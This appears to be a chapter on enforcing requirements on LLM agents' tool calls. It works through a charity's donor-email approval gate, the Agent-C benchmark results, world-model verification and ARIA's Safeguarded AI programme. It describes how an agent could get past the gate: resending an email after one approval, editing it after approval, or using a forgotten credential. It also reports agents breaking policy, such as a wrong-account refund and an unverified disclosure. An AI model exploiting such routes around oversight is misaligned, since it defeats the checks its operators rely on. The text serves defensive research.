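A language model produces text, and other software must act on that text before an email is sent. Engineers can therefore write requirements for the tool calls and enforce them in ordinary software, without specifying the neural network. This answers much of the case against applying model-based engineering to AI. The requirements apply at the tool interface and cover any text the language model might write, so engineers do not have to list the possible inputs. Any breach appears in the record of tool calls, and the enforcing software works the same way whether or not the language model has detected that it is being tested.

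A system model for the donor agent might contain these parts and permissions, which are illustrative:

| Part | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Propose tool calls | Run them |
| Database tool | Read donor records | Change or export them |
| Drafting tool | Save a draft email | Send it |
| Approval screen | Record a staff member's decision | Take input from the language model |
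| Gate | Pass approved emails to the mail server | Change them |
| Mail server | Send what the gate passes on | Accept email from any other source |

The charity's requirement is that no email leaves before a named person approves it. Let *S* be the set of named staff, and let **O** *p* ("once") be true if *p* is true now or was true at some earlier time. Then

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{send}(m) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\exists s \in S.\ \text{approve}(s, m)\big).$$

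Here *m* has to be the complete email, with its recipients and attachments. If it were only a draft's number, the agent could change the text after approval. The gate therefore stores a hash of each email that a staff member approves and compares it with the email in each send request. Consider this sequence:

| Step | Event | Response of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent drafts email A | None |
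| 2 | A named staff member approves A | Stores the hash of A |
| 3 | The agent changes a figure, which produces email B | None |
| 4 | The agent asks to send B | Blocks it |
| 5 | The agent asks to send A | Sends it |
| 6 | The agent asks to send A again | Sends it again |

The formula is true of the whole sequence, including step 6, so one approval would let the agent send the same email a thousand times. The charity can correct this by requiring that, at every moment,

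$$\text{number of times } m \text{ was sent} \;\le\; \text{number of approvals of } m,$$

counting only approvals by named staff. This also implies the original requirement, since the first sending needs at least one approval.

As evidence, an engineer can prove that the gate's short program never passes on an email without an unused approval, test that the mail server rejects every other sender, and query the system model for other routes from the language model to the outside world, such as a web browser. Somebody also has to check that the agent cannot obtain a staff member's password. The PocketOS incident suggests that the most doubtful assumption is that the system model includes every route. With a forgotten credential, the agent could bypass the gate even though the proof about the gate is correct.

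Unlike TaxiNet's test results, the proof remains valid when the charity replaces its language model, because it does not depend on what the model writes. If the charity adds a tool, however, it must repeat the search for other routes.

Tests of the agent alone would support much weaker claims. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* describes a hypothetical case of 10,000 tests without a leak and distinguishes four claims: nobody saw a leak, the agent passed the evaluation, it will not leak in deployment, and it cannot leak. Even if the tests were independent and typical of real use, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the leak rate at 99.9% confidence would be about one in 1,450 conversations, which could mean a leak every two weeks at 100 conversations a day.

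### Requirement languages for tool calls

Researchers have built languages for writing such rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Agent-C. For example, an engineer can use it to require a shop's agent to look up a customer by email before opening an order, and to open only orders that belong to that customer. Agent-C keeps a record of all tool calls and their results. Before each new call runs, it translates the rules into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether adding the call to the record would break any rule. If so, the language model has to generate a different call.

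Kamath and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They measured conformance, which is how well the agent's tool calls followed the policy, and utility, which is the share of tasks the agent completed while following the policy.

| Language model | Conformance without rules enforced | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without rules enforced | Utility with Agent-C |
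|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

For language models with public weights, average conformance rose from 38% to 100%. It reached 74% with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge the first, and 82% with the rule language from *AgentSpec* (2025). In one test, the agent with DynaGuard disclosed a customer's order details without checking who was asking. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without enforcement tried to refund a purchase to the wrong account, although its instructions prohibited this.

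Agent-C blocks any call that breaks its rules, so the 100% figures show that the checker works and that the team wrote rules that match the policy. The utility figures are more informative, because enforcement could easily have stopped agents from finishing their work. Instead, agents completed slightly more tasks within the policy with enforcement than without it. About a quarter of the tasks still failed with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so following the rules does not ensure that an agent completes its task. Newer language models have replaced both of those in the table and may break fewer rules without enforcement.

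These results also depend on narrow tools. A call to return an order has a clear meaning, but an agent with a web browser may have only general calls such as "click" and "type", so the call that submitted the false police tip could look just like one that submits a search. The charity can avoid this by giving its agent only the tools it needs. This principle, known as least privilege, is the first of ten for managing the risks of agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). If an agent has to browse the web or run commands, an engineer must predict what each call will do.

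### Disclosure in paraphrase

Suppose a donor named Mrs Hall has given £50,000 and asked to remain anonymous. The charity adds a requirement that the agent not disclose confidential information, even in paraphrase. A program can search outgoing emails for "Hall" and "50,000", but it would miss "our largest gift this year came from the lady who runs the village bakery", which identifies her to anyone who knows the village. Whether that sentence is a disclosure depends on what its readers already know, and the record of tool calls does not contain that information.

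A stricter definition avoids guessing what readers know. Let *D* and *D′* be two versions of the database that differ only in confidential fields, and let *E* be the emails that the agent sends to outsiders. The agent discloses nothing in its emails if, with everything else the same,

$$E(D) = E(D') \quad \text{for every such pair.}$$

This definition compares two runs, but only one takes place, so a monitor watching that run cannot check the definition directly. The definition is also too strict for the charity. A letter thanking Mrs Hall for her £50,000 violates it, even though she is the one person who is allowed to read that figure.

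The charity could use a rule on tool calls to block all email to outsiders once the agent has read a confidential record. This would stop the agent from disclosing the record in paraphrase by email, but it would also prevent it from writing most thank-you letters. The charity could instead use a second language model to look for disclosures, but that model would be a learned component with its own error rate. Or it could rely on the staff member who approves each email, who may know about the bakery but may also be on the two-hundredth email of the day. The approval requirement guarantees that someone approved the email, but not that they checked it carefully.

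The problem remains in languages with flexible vocabulary. *RvLLM* (2025) lets experts define their own terms, such as "is chewing gum" or "is in the railway", and describe each one in ordinary English. An expert could define "reveals a confidential fact" this way, and the rule that uses it would be exact, but someone or something would still have to interpret each email to decide whether the term applies.

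### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach, which covers the consequences of actions as well as the actions themselves. They call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
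- A *verifier* provides a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the donor agent, the world model would have to describe who reads an email and what they can work out from it. A requirement could then forbid the outcome "an outsider learns who gave the £50,000", however the agent words the email.

The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 means there is no world model. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a set of cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a description proved consistent with the laws of physics. At level 5, the specification holds in every possible world, so no world model is needed. Specifications have a similar scale, from no specification at level 0 to a complete encoding of everything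 people might want at level 7. The approval rule for emails would be at level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. A logical rule that relies on a trained network to recognise disclosures would be at level 4.

People are especially hard to describe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could give a set of things each person might do and require the verifier to check all of them. The proof about the charity's gate treats the language model this way, by allowing for any text the model might produce. A larger set makes the conclusion safer, but a set that included every possible reader of an email would again rule out most emails.

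### Is the world too complicated to describe?

Dalrymple and colleagues answer this objection in three ways. They reply first that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With ε = 0.0001, this is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. The formula is sound, but using it requires evidence for the value of ε, and that evidence is lacking for situations nobody foresaw.

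Their next reply is that an AI system able to carry out elaborate, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a harmful plan needs accurate predictions along only one course of events, while a guarantee has to cover every course the system might take. The predictions might also exist only inside a network that nobody can audit.

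They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit. This is their best reply, because others can then challenge the assumptions, although stating them does not show that they are true.

Later work has examined learned world models more closely. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or later updates can also lead to unsafe decisions. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises a related mathematical bound on harm, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and others. The bound holds only if the true description of the world is among the theories the system considers. If every theory omitted the fact that villagers know who runs the bakery, the calculated risk of disclosure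 could be too low. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a formally analysable description of their surroundings as they learn, and measure its errors. The paper presents this as a vision, supported by earlier results on separate parts of the task.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in the sources is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. Its aims were to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

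Both aims have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that AI had improved faster than he expected, so he no longer saw much value in paying a dedicated team to develop AI that could use the programme's tools. ARIA cancelled that work and moved its £18 million budget into the tools themselves. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new director, Nora Ammann, judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and directs the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

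That choice has a precedent. In an earlier US defence programme, formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. The world is also easier to describe in cybersecurity. A firewall's surroundings consist largely of incoming data, and a verifier can allow that data to take any value. Energy grids, medical devices and clinical trials, which Ammann lists as later applications, need much more detailed descriptions. The current programme ends in late 2027, and as of May 2026 it had not yet allocated all its money for applications.

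### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that formal verification was often hard even for relatively simple programs, and hoped AI would make it easier. AI can now write long machine-checked proofs, as it did for ScenicProver's drone, which greatly weakens the objection that proofs cost too much or need too many specialists. A proof checker is also harder for an AI system to cheat than tests are, because a proof has to cover every case.

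Writing specifications has become easier too. Kamath and colleagues found that leading language models can translate English policies into Agent-C's rules. But a translated rule can still differ from what was intended, as the rule that allowed repeated sending did, and a proof checker cannot detect that. Ammann expects people's trust to depend increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them, and she is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. In her thesis, she also leaves open how much the programme can gain from AI if the AI proves unreliable or hard to steer.

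The objections about describing the world are almost as strong as before. An AI system could prove within minutes that the charity's gate passes on only approved emails. But somebody has to look at the mail server to find out whether an old password still opens it, and somebody has to know the village to tell whether a sentence identifies Mrs Hall.
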